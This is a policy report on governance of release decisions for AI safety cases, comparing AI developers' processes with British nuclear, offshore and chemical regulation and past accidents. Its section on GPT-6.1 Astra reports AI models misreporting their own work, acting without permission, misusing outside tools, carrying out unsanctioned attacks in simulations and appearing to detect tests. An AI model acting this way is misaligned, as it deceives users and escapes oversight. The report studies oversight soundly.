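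The decision-maker writes the **Personal Understanding Statement**, a small argument, in the style of a safety case, that they understand enough to decide. It covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to consider. Someone could fully understand the first three and still answer the wrong question, for example by debating how to release a model when the real choice is whether to train it further.

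For each subject, the decision-maker should be able to trace the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict how the case would change if an assumption changed, challenge the case, and say how it could be revised. Suggested tests include asking the decision-maker to defend the case without help from AI and to find the flaw in plausible AI-written reasoning.

A chief executive can't master every test result, so Barrett and colleagues let decision-makers rely on somebody else's understanding, provided they say where they do so and why the trust is justified. Decision-makers also keep a register of what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. Not knowing how a test works may be harmless if only its result matters. If the decision does depend on the missing knowledge, they must acquire it, justify relying on someone who has it, or not decide. The process ends with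 a verdict on whether their understanding is sufficient, sufficient with reservations or insufficient, and a third party can inspect the record behind it.

#### The two trials

In the main trial, four people spent 12 weeks playing the experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to help write the robots' software. The team hoped to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming as part of its own, but that case covered only use inside Google, where DeepMind could make assumptions about oversight. The team also took DeepMind's harm threshold to be above $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted losses kept below $10 million.

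The team responded by restricting the agent to product developers and adding controls. It also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether RobotCorp should invest in better controls and more evidence for a later deployment decision. A conventional sign-off might have led to a simple rejection or a more elaborate defence of the original plan.

In the second trial, the team sketched how the method would apply to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. They chose the book because the stakes and the uncertainty were both extreme. They thought the method still applied, but with more reliance on theory and indirect evidence, since there was no specific system to examine.

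Barrett and colleagues devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but did not try them out, so the trials don't show whether the tests can distinguish a decision-maker who understands a case from one who has rehearsed it, or whether people who pass make better decisions. The trials do show that a team can write these documents and find problems by doing so. The method's developer supported the team, and because the company was fictional, nobody was under real pressure to launch.

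Still, one encouraging result is that preparing the personal statement revealed gaps in knowledge even among team members who had worked on the Understanding Basis. A busy executive would probably discover more. But the executive might be relying on a technology chief, who relies on a research head, who relies on the safety engineers, and Barrett and colleagues leave open what would justify such a chain of trust. Until someone tests the full method, a board could try a small part of it by asking the chief executive to explain, without notes, what would happen to the safety case if the main monitor failed.

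### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) separates advice from decisions. Staff send test results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the group also considers a Safeguards Report, which sets out the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards that would prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. Together, the two reports contain much of what a safety case would.

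The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones or different conditions. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing severe risks.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. It appoints the group's members and chair, and can renew the members' one-year terms. The Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* reported that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment for the release of the o1 model in 2024.

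OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary. It also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead with major deployments. But its decision-making rules don't expressly require leadership to explain why it departed from the group's advice, and a later investigator would want that explanation most.

The advisory group's role in OpenAI's stage-by-stage safety reviews is less clear. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, which leaves open whether the group sees all of them. OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the 2025 text may not fully describe how the company made its decisions that autumn.

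#### The refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest public example of a refusal came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company had planned to launch it in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was more deceptive, in that it didn't always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. thezvi, who quotes the interview, adds that OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. OpenAI thus refused to release this version and in effect sent the underlying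 model back for more work.

No safety case is publicly known to have played a part in OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, attributes the decision to internal testing and mentions neither a safety case nor the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases a day later, and The Indian Express notes that they don't cover deployment. OpenAI mentions both the decision and its new safety cases in the opening paragraph of its November post, but doesn't connect them there. It may have used an internal document that resembled a safety case, but outsiders have no evidence of one.

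The public explanation also rests on a comparison with the previous model, which is a weak standard if that model has serious problems. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) points out that, on the day OpenAI confirmed the decision, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Even so, a later model would not be safe enough just because it matched GPT-6 Astra.

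The refusal is good evidence that OpenAI will cancel a launch when its safety staff object. It is weaker evidence of what happens when safety and sales conflict, because customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work. thezvi notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. But the decision did have drawbacks for OpenAI. Jackson observes that it came just before the company's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic in response.

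### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Before going ahead with a model that needed stronger safeguards, they had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and selects some of the company's directors. The board and the trust could therefore object before the release, but the policy did not require their consent.

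In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to center on recurring risk reports, which METR has reviewed. These reports can cover dangers that build up across several models, but a report or its outside review may come too late to inform a particular release, as METR's review of Opus 4.6 did.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework give safety cases a more explicit role in the decision. Once a model reaches a capability level DeepMind considers critical, the company may make it generally available only after a corporate governance body has judged the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version lists three internal councils as examples of bodies that might approve the company's response. In September 2025, DeepMind extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research.

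| Developer and date of rules | Who decides | What they decide from | Who oversees them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Chief executive or a designated person | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, with the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Safety and Security Committee; the board can reverse decisions |
| Anthropic, 2025 (since rewritten) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Capability and safeguards reports | The board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, informed in advance |
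| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A corporate governance body | A safety case for each critical capability level reached | Not assigned to a named outside body |

OpenAI and Anthropic are clearer about which person answers for the decision, while DeepMind is clearer about which document must support it. A good process needs both. When a council approves a case collectively, each member can later say that the others understood the part that failed. A chief executive who decides alone is clearly responsible, but without an adequate case, nobody knows what reasoning to correct.

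### When the people who decide also gain

At all three companies, the people who make the final decision work for a business that earns money from releases. Jackson credits OpenAI for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that no private company should make that decision, because each has strong financial reasons to offer the best model and its competitors may be less careful.

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw safety reports for 12 of the company's frontier model launches. After resigning in 2026, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks necessary, according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Both statements can be true, since a company can stop for the most obvious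 problems and still rush routine decisions.

Pressure can also affect the advice before it reaches the decision-maker. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes the chief research officer, Mark Chen, as saying safety work needed an earlier and more direct role in product and launch decisions. This is a reasonable argument for having safety staff help produce the case, since they can influence a model's design before it is finished. The argument is weaker for the people who advise on release, because they would report to an executive with research goals to meet. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI also broke up its preparedness team, and calls this the third safety structure the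 company has dismantled.

According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says its autumn pause hurt its competitive position, and that it paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. The company wants shared standards so that more careful developers don't fall behind, but leaves open who would enforce them.

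OpenAI also reserved the right in 2025 to adjust its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It could do so only if it acknowledged the change publicly, judged that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but the executives who would benefit from weaker requirements would also decide whether the conditions had been met.

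#### What a board can do

At OpenAI, leadership appoints its own advisory group and can decline to reappoint a difficult member after a year. The board could instead appoint the members itself, for longer terms, and let them approach the board directly.

OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but a reversal after release can't undo harm that has already happened. The Safety and Security Committee could therefore require leadership to get its consent before overruling the advisory group or releasing a model with a serious defeater still open. Management would keep control of ordinary launches, and the committee would concentrate on the few where the company's own advisers disagreed. thezvi goes further and wants the board and technical staff, as well as the senior managers OpenAI proposes, to have vetoes over training.

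Directors need information that management hasn't selected. They can hire their own technical adviser, read the full review instead of a presentation, and speak privately with people who object. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, the researchers addressed an open letter to the board, the committee and the advisory group, among others. OpenAI denies that it dismissed them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, a board should want to hear objections while the people making them still work on the system.

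Finally, a board can review what it pays executives for. If a chief executive's bonus depends on a launch date, a safety case does little to counter the incentive to meet that date. The board can stop tying the bonus to the date, or take the decision away from anyone with a large personal stake in its timing.

These measures reduce the conflict but can't remove it, because most directors are also responsible for keeping the company in business. OpenAI's directors have a stronger basis for refusing a launch, since they must consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. They still depend on the company's staff for most of what they know, and any investor or customer who wants a launch can reach them. Jackson's alternative is to let governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

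## When the regulator is both reviewer and decision-maker

In Britain, the regulator that assesses the safety case for a nuclear power station or offshore oil platform also decides whether the operator may go ahead, so nobody with a launch date or a bonus at stake has the final say. But no second body has to agree before the operator starts work, so if the regulator misreads the case, the mistake may go uncaught.

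### Nuclear sites

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has regulated nuclear sites in Great Britain since 2014. *Regulatory Requirements to support new nuclear build* (Exley, 2024) describes three main parts of ONR's work on a new reactor. ONR first offers a voluntary assessment of the general design. It then decides whether to license an operator for a particular site. After that, it controls construction, commissioning and operation through permissions under the licence.

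The licence alone does not allow the operator to build a reactor. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), ONR can grant a licence when it is satisfied with the organisation and with a report on the suitability of the site. The safety report for construction can come later, but the operator needs it before any building work that matters for nuclear safety, which usually starts with the first structural concrete. ONR sees advantages in licensing early, because the operator then has to develop the rest of the safety case under the licence conditions.

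There are 36 standard conditions, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, a commentary by barristers. They give ONR six legal powers: specification, approval, consent, direction, agreement and notification. ONR can use them to create a hold point, a stage that the operator may not pass without permission. A hold point typically works like this:

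1. ONR tells the operator in writing not to continue with an activity.
2. The operator submits the safety case for that activity.
3. ONR's specialist inspectors assess it against the regulator's published Safety Assessment Principles.
4. ONR issues a written consent or withholds it.

Under the conditions in ONR's *Licence condition handbook*, it can also change or withdraw a consent later.

Other public bodies make decisions about the same project, but none of them rules on the nuclear safety case. The Environment Agency issues permits, for example, and the project may need planning consent. Within ONR, the inspectors who assess a case need not be the people who decide on it, but the same person oversees both roles. Mike Finnerty signed the 2026 guide as both chief executive and chief nuclear inspector.

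### Offshore installations

Offshore operators need the regulator's acceptance, a formal decision that the safety case is adequate. The current rules are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. HSE and the Secretary of State act jointly as the "competent authority" for oil and gas, while HSE acts alone for carbon storage and hydrogen.

For a new production platform, the process runs as follows:

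1. **Design.** The operator describes the planned installation early enough to change the design in response to comments. The authority must either comment or confirm that it has nothing to say.
2. **Verification.** Before completing the design, the operator arranges for an independent verifier to examine the equipment that prevents or limits major accidents. Verifiers may not check anything for which they have been responsible, and the operator must record their reservations.
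3. **Submission.** The operator sends in the safety case at least six months before starting operation, unless the authority allows less time. The case must show that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the risks and chosen suitable controls.
4. **Assessment.** The authority can require more information and changes to the case.
5. **Acceptance.** The operator may not start until the authority has accepted the case. Breaking this rule is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

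Once the installation is running, the operator must follow the procedures in the accepted case that affect health, safety or the environment. The authority can order revisions if it explains why they are necessary. If the operator's revisions are not good enough, the authority can suspend the case, and the installation must then stop operating.

### Major chemical sites

*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015), known as COMAH, cover chemical plants and similar sites. Upper-tier sites, which have the largest quantities of dangerous substances, must produce a safety report. HSE and the relevant environment agency examine the report together, but ONR takes HSE's place if the site is nuclear.

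The authority examines the report and sends the operator its conclusions. It does not accept or approve the report. The operator of a new upper-tier site may not start construction or operation until it has received the conclusions, but the regulations do not require them to be favourable. For example, if the authority concludes that a report underestimates the risk of fire at one storage tank, the operator may still start after receiving the conclusions, unless the authority prohibits it from doing so.

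The authority must prohibit operation if the operator's measures to prevent or limit major accidents are "seriously deficient". It may prohibit operation if the operator misses the deadline for a required document. It has to give reasons in either case, and the operator can appeal to an employment tribunal. For lesser faults, inspectors can issue an improvement notice, which orders the operator to fix them.

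| Regime | What a new site needs before operating | While the assessment is unfinished | How the authority stops a running site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | A licence, then ONR's permission at each hold point | Work stays at the hold point | Directs the operator, or withdraws a consent |
| Offshore | Acceptance of the safety case | The installation may not operate | Suspends the case or prohibits operation |
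| Major chemical sites | The authority's conclusions on the safety report | A new site waits, but an existing site carries on | Prohibits operation, and must do so if measures are seriously deficient |

The burden of proof is therefore on an offshore operator, which has to persuade the authority before it can start, whereas at an existing chemical site the authority is obliged to stop operations only if it finds a serious deficiency. The chemical regime does have an advantage for independence, because an authority that never accepted a report has less to defend when its inspectors later find something wrong at the site.

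### Why regulators hold both roles

**Expertise is scarce.** ONR says that its resources are finite and that it schedules requests for advice and licence applications around its other work. If Britain created a second body to decide on nuclear safety cases, that body would need some of the same specialists. Otherwise it would have to rely on ONR's review and would add little.

**One body is responsible for the result.** A regulator that both reviews and decides can't claim that it only advised, or that it trusted somebody else's advice. By contrast, each of the three organisations that signed off the Nimrod safety case could blame the other two.

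**The reviewer can insist on seeing the evidence.** An offshore operator that withholds information the authority needs will not get its case accepted. The embedded assessors at OpenAI can ask for more access but must accept the company's answer. A regulator could use its powers on behalf of a separate reviewer, but the reviewer would first have to convince it that each request was worth making.

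**The regulator can act directly on its findings.** If its inspectors discover that a chemical site's emergency shutdown system doesn't work, the regulator can issue a prohibition notice without persuading another organisation. A separate decision-maker would have to understand the finding first, and the plant might keep running in the meantime.

A regulator that has examined the evidence is also more likely to understand what it is deciding, and its inspectors should easily pass most of Barrett and colleagues' tests of understanding.

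These reasons are strongest when the subject is highly technical and few people outside the industry know it well. But those are also the cases where outsiders find it hardest to notice the regulator's mistakes.

### Independence problems

#### Nobody checks the reviewer's errors

An operator will complain if a regulator wrongly rejects its safety case, but it has no reason to complain about a wrongful acceptance and may not know that the decision was wrong.

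The offshore appeal rules have the same imbalance. An operator can appeal to the Secretary of State if the authority rejects, suspends or orders revisions to its safety case, but nobody has a right under the regulations to appeal against an acceptance. A worker who believes the authority has missed a fire risk can report it in confidence, but the authority then reviews its own decision. A court can rule on whether the decision was lawful, but judges don't normally reassess the engineering.

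The regulator therefore hears about wrongful refusals within weeks, while a wrongful acceptance may stay hidden until an accident, which could take decades or never happen. It gets much better feedback on whether it is too strict than on whether it is too lenient.

A separate decision-maker corrects this only by examining the case. In the earlier example of 1,000 safety cases, a single reviewer passed 90 flawed ones. If a separate decision-maker approves everything the reviewer passes, all 90 still go ahead. If the decision-maker questions the reviewer closely and catches a fifth of those flawed cases, 72 go ahead. Combining the roles therefore lets through 18 more flawed cases than close questioning would, but it makes no difference if the alternative is a minister who approves everything the reviewer passes.

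#### The regulator judges its own advice

Regulators comment on designs long before they decide on them, and in the offshore industry they are required to. ONR offers early advice, for a fee, so that an applicant can submit a "right first time" application.

Suppose ONR advises a company to rely on a particular cooling system and the company spends two years designing it. If an inspector later finds that the system could fail in a flood, ONR has to tell the company that the advice was bad. The inspector may be tempted to look for reasons to think a flood is unlikely. Even if the advice was good, inspectors who have discussed a design for years may stop questioning the assumptions they agreed on at the start.

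ONR states that its acceptance of a general design does not guarantee a site licence. It remains legally free to refuse a licence, but doing so after accepting the design would still be embarrassing and expensive. A high acceptance rate under this system is hard to interpret because it could mean that early advice improved designs, or that the regulator had already committed itself by the time the case arrived.

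Early advice is still worth having in most cases, but the people who gave it are poorly placed to judge it.

#### Pressure about the decision shapes the finding

Inspectors who know what a finding will lead to may word it differently. Under the COMAH rules, the authority must shut down a site, or the affected part of it, if the measures there are found to be "seriously deficient". An inspector who thinks closure would be excessive, or who expects the operator to fight it, could write that the measures "need significant improvement" instead. The rule removes the authority's discretion over the decision, but the authority can regain some of it through how inspectors word their findings. Nothing suggests that British inspectors routinely do this, although the rule gives them an incentive to.

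Deadlines have a similar effect. ONR's 2026 guide mentions a partnership between Britain and the United States that aims, among other things, to shorten the time to get a site licence. When one body both reviews and decides, a target for faster decisions also applies to its assessments. ONR says a project's fit with government energy policy does not determine whether it gets a licence. That keeps policy out of the licensing criteria, but inspectors will still know which projects ministers want.

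Ministers can put pressure on a separate reviewer too. But when one organisation both reviews and decides, its managers can ask for changes to a finding while it is still a draft, and outsiders may see only the final version.

#### Reliance on industry invites capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. This can happen through bribery, or because the regulator depends on the industry for information, staff and ideas about what is normal.

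Safety cases may make regulatory capture more likely. Buhl and colleagues point out that reviewing a case calls for subjective judgement, which makes it possible for reviewers to favour a company. A regulator that doesn't have to write detailed rules may also rely on companies to tell it what good practice is, and so fail to build its own expertise. But they add that lobbyists may find it easier to influence detailed rules than the review of individual cases, so replacing safety cases with rules would not necessarily reduce capture.

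In British waters, the law requires operators to help the authority develop standards and guidance on best practice. They know the equipment, so the standards would probably be worse without them. But the authority may then judge the operators' safety cases against ideas that the operators supplied.

Japan's parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident described the country's nuclear regulators as captured, and concluded that the power company had used its closeness to them to weaken regulation. In a more personal case of dependence, the US Interior Department's inspector general reported in 2010 that an offshore inspector had carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with it.

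A company can capture a regulator that only reviews safety cases or only decides on them. When the regulator does both, a company that captures it influences both the finding and the decision.

#### Fear of blame favours refusal or delay

The previous two problems make a regulator too lenient, but fear of blame can make it too strict. If it approves a plant that explodes, there will be an inquiry into the approval, but if it asks for another year of analysis, few people will ever know who would have benefited from the plant.

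Suppose a company wants to replace an old plant, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal accident each year, with a new one for which the best estimate is 1 in 10,000. Each year of delay adds 9 in 10,000 to the chance of a fatal accident. An official concerned mainly with blame may still prefer to wait, because people would blame the operator for an accident at the old plant but would partly blame the regulator for one at the new plant.

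A regulator that both reviews and decides can delay a case by asking more questions, without refusing it. The offshore regulations tell operators how early to submit a case but set no date by which the authority must decide. The COMAH authority must send its conclusions "within a reasonable period of time". A separate reviewer would eventually have to hand over a report, and everyone could then see who was responsible for the delay.

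The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which reported to the British government in November 2025, argued that nuclear regulation had become too risk-averse. Slow decisions alone don't prove this, since an applicant may have submitted a poor case. After a disaster, fear of being blamed for an approval probably influences a regulator more than pressure to approve does. The reverse is probably true after years of expensive delays, when asking for more evidence looks reckless.

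### Promoting the industry is a separate conflict

A regulator that both reviews and decides has a different conflict from one that promotes the industry, and either can occur without the other, though people often treat them as the same problem. When one regulator has both roles, nobody may catch its mistakes, even if it has no stake in the outcome. A regulator that has to promote drilling or earn money from it has a reason to approve even when it sees the danger.

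#### Piper Alpha

The disaster on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea began on the night of 6 July 1988, when workers started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and ignited.

When the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, Britain's Department of Energy was responsible for both offshore safety and encouraging oil and gas production. One of its inspectors had visited the platform weeks earlier. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the department's inspections had missed obvious faults and were so superficial that they were of little use as a test of how the platform managed safety.

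Cullen recommended moving offshore safety to HSE, which had no role in promoting production, and the government did so in 1991. But his criticism was largely about the quality of the inspections. A conflict of interest may help explain why the department tolerated weak inspections, but a shortage of inspectors and an outdated approach would have produced much the same result.

The safety authority is still separate from the body that licenses production, and must tell that body immediately if an operator can no longer meet its legal duties. But since 2015, the Secretary of State, whose department also makes energy policy, has been half of the competent authority for oil and gas. The Secretary of State also receives operators' appeals against that authority's decisions.

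#### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for almost three months.

The US regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which also employed the inspector who was looking for a new job. MMS leased seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and regulated the safety of their drilling. The National Commission that investigated the disaster concluded in January 2011 that revenue had taken priority over safety. It also found that MMS lacked the resources, training and experience in petroleum engineering to oversee drilling.

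MMS had approved BP's plan for responding to an oil spill in the Gulf, although the plan listed walruses, which don't live there, among the animals that a spill might harm. An attentive reader should have noticed the error, so the approval suggests that MMS didn't examine the plan properly. Either a wish for revenue or a shortage of qualified staff could explain that.

The US government broke up MMS. Since 2011, one bureau has handled leasing, another safety, and a separate office has collected the money.

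Charging applicants for regulation is a milder arrangement than collecting royalties. ONR recovers the cost of its licensing work from applicants, and HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* explains that the authority for chemical sites recovers its costs too. Applicants pay for the assessment whether the answer is yes or no, while MMS earned royalties only if companies produced oil. ONR also has a "growth duty", under which British regulators must take economic growth into account. This is much weaker than a duty to promote nuclear power, but applicants can cite it when they complain about delay.

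### The opposite fault: Boeing's 737 MAX

A regulator can also fail by leaving too much of the review to the producer. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft. Under a long-standing system of delegation, Boeing employees did much of the checking for the FAA. They knew the aircraft far better than FAA staff did, but they worked for a company that was competing with Airbus and wanted the aircraft certified quickly.

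During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about the software to assess independently whether Boeing's checks on it were adequate. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of the employees acting for the FAA. In 2020 a committee of the House of Representatives criticised both Boeing and the FAA's oversight.

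The FAA was formally the decision-maker, but it had delegated so much of the review that it didn't know what it was approving. Congress had removed promoting aviation from the agency's main duties in 1996, after an earlier crash, but that did not keep the agency independent of the industry.

Regulators have to delegate some checks, because no regulator can check every part of an airliner. The offshore regime also relies on verifiers that operators arrange, but its rules require the verifiers to be independent of the management systems responsible for what they examine, and the authority still assesses the safety case itself.

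### What the accidents imply about holding both roles

| Accident | Who reviewed | Who decided | Duty to promote or earn revenue? | Main weakness in oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha, 1988 | Department of Energy | Department of Energy | Yes | Superficial inspections |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | MMS | MMS | Yes | Too little expertise, and priority for revenue |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Largely Boeing staff acting for the FAA | FAA | Promotion no longer a main duty | FAA knew too little about MCAS |

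None of these accidents is a good test of whether one regulator should both review and decide. At Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon, the regulator had both roles and also an interest in production, so nobody can separate the effects of combining the roles from the effects of that interest. Neither installation operated under a safety case regime. The regulators failed at inspecting sites and approving plans, which are related to reviewing a safety case but not the same.

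After Piper Alpha, Britain took offshore safety away from the department that promoted production, then gave HSE the power both to assess and to accept safety cases. The US government separated safety from leasing and revenue, but its new safety bureau still reviews drilling plans and decides on permits. Both governments evidently thought a regulator's interest in production was a more urgent problem than its being both reviewer and decision-maker. They may have been wrong to leave the roles together, but they had just seen a regulator fail and had good reason to look for causes.

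The 737 MAX shows that separating the reviewer from the decision-maker is not always safer. Employees of Boeing, the producer, did much of the reviewing for the FAA, which made the result worse than an ordinary combined review. A government that takes the review away from a regulator therefore needs to ensure that the new reviewer is independent of the company and that the regulator keeps enough experts to challenge the reviews it receives.

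In all three cases, the regulator also knew too little about what it was overseeing. Changing who decides would not have fixed that.

### Do safety case regimes reduce accidents?

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for them, citing a 2021 paper by Habli and co-authors. Habli also co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments* and does not oppose the method, so his view of the evidence deserves some weight.

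A 2017 study by Rinehart and colleagues found that practitioners mostly think safety cases are effective. Practitioners can tell whether writing a case helped them find a hazard, but they are less able to tell whether it prevented a disaster, because most installations never have one, with or without a safety case. Critics such as Nancy Leveson warn that a case can create false confidence, as it did with the Nimrod aircraft.

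Disasters are too rare for the obvious comparison to settle much. Suppose an industry has one major disaster every 20 years on average, and a new regime halves that rate. If disasters occur independently at a constant rate *λ* per year, the probability of having none in *T* years is

P(no disasters) = e^(−*λT*)

Over 30 years, this gives a 22% chance of no disasters under the old rate (*λ* = 0.05) and a 47% chance under the new one (*λ* = 0.025). Thirty disaster-free years would be only about twice as likely if the regime worked as if it didn't. Ruling out the old rate with 95% confidence would take about 60 years without a disaster.

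Britain has had its offshore safety case regime for a little over 30 years, with no accident on the scale of Piper Alpha. That is encouraging, but British waters had seen only one accident of that size before. The government also changed the regulator, and operators improved their equipment and emergency procedures, so even if offshore work did become safer, safety cases might explain only part of the improvement.

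The National Commission on Deepwater Horizon reported that, from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in US waters died at more than four times the rate per hour worked of those in European waters. Many of the same companies operated in both places, so differences between companies are less likely to explain the gap. European regulators generally required operators to show how they controlled their risks, while the United States relied more on detailed rules.

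But the kinds of work and installation differed, and so did working conditions and the regulators' resources. Norway, a large part of the European industry, also achieved a good record without requiring a regulator to formally accept safety cases, as Britain did. The comparison therefore supports making operators responsible for managing their risks more than it supports having a regulator accept safety cases. Most of the deaths were in ordinary workplace accidents, such as falls and lifting accidents, which a company can reduce without getting better at preventing explosions.

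Regulators could learn faster from events that are closely related to disasters but more common, such as gas leaks. If leaks declined first at the installations that adopted safety cases first, while leaks at other installations stayed the same, that would be much better evidence that safety cases work than the absence of another Piper Alpha. Britain applied its regime to the whole offshore industry within a few years, so it had little opportunity to make that comparison.

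## Ways to check a regulator that holds both roles

A country can leave both roles with its regulator and still have someone else check for the regulator's mistakes. Buhl and colleagues suggest an appeals process or regular audits for a body that reviews AI safety cases, but don't work out the details of either. Nuclear regulators have tried both, along with several other checks.

### Separate staff for assessment and sign-off

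The easiest check to set up is to have one group of staff inside the regulator assess the safety case and another decide on it. The assessors sign their finding, and the decision-maker can question it but not edit it. A manager who wants to approve a doubtful case then has to overrule the assessors in writing.

A regulator that both reviews and decides can give the two jobs to different people, roughly as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. Its staff assess a reactor application and publish a safety evaluation, and five commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, make the main licensing decisions. In February 2012 the commissioners approved two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia by four votes to one. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against because he wanted a binding commitment to apply the lessons of the Fukushima accident, and his dissent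 put that objection on record. But staff and commissioners work from the same guidance, so they can miss the same problems.

*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the final report of the British taskforce led by Fingleton (2025), proposed that on important projects the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency each ask someone outside the project team to challenge "overly conservative" decisions. That would counter the fear of blame that makes regulators too strict, but it would do nothing about safety cases they wrongly accept. A regulator could address both problems by telling the challenger to argue against whichever decision the team is about to make.

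### A standing committee that advises in public

Outside experts can examine the regulator's assessment before the decision and publish their findings. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has done this by law since 1957. It has up to 15 members, whom the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appoint for four-year terms. The committee questions the NRC's staff and the applicant, mostly in public meetings, then writes to the commissioners. They can reject its advice, but its report on a reactor application becomes part of the public record.

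In 2020 the committee pressed a question about a small reactor designed by NuScale. After some accidents, steam would condense into water containing little boron, which absorbs neutrons. If that water reached the core, it could restart the chain reaction. NuScale changed the design so the water would mix better, and the committee then supported certification.

A committee like this helps most when a regulator has to judge a design it has advised on for years, but it adds another round of meetings to every major application. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's work to the legal minimum and to focus its licensing reviews on novel or otherwise notable issues. That is a sensible way to save time if someone other than the applicant decides what counts as novel. Another weakness is that the commissioners choose the people who check their staff's work.

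### Published guidance and reasons

If a regulator publishes its standards, outsiders can check whether it follows them and whether they make sense. One of ONR's targets concerns the radiation dose that people outside a nuclear site receive from its normal operation. British policy treats a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death from work activities as broadly acceptable for a member of the public. ONR assumes that the risk of a fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, by 5% per sievert. The target is therefore:

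target dose = 10^-6 per year ÷ 0.05 per sievert

= 2 × 10^-5 sieverts per year

= 0.02 millisieverts per year

Below this level, ONR doesn't think it worth examining the safety case further, but the operator must still make any improvement that is reasonably practicable.

Because ONR had published the target and its basis, Fingleton's taskforce could check the calculation and object to the result. Publication also lets critics and supporters argue about the same number. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, which is 135 times the target. People may still reasonably expect a company to avoid a small extra risk if avoiding it is cheap, so the comparison doesn't prove the target wrong.

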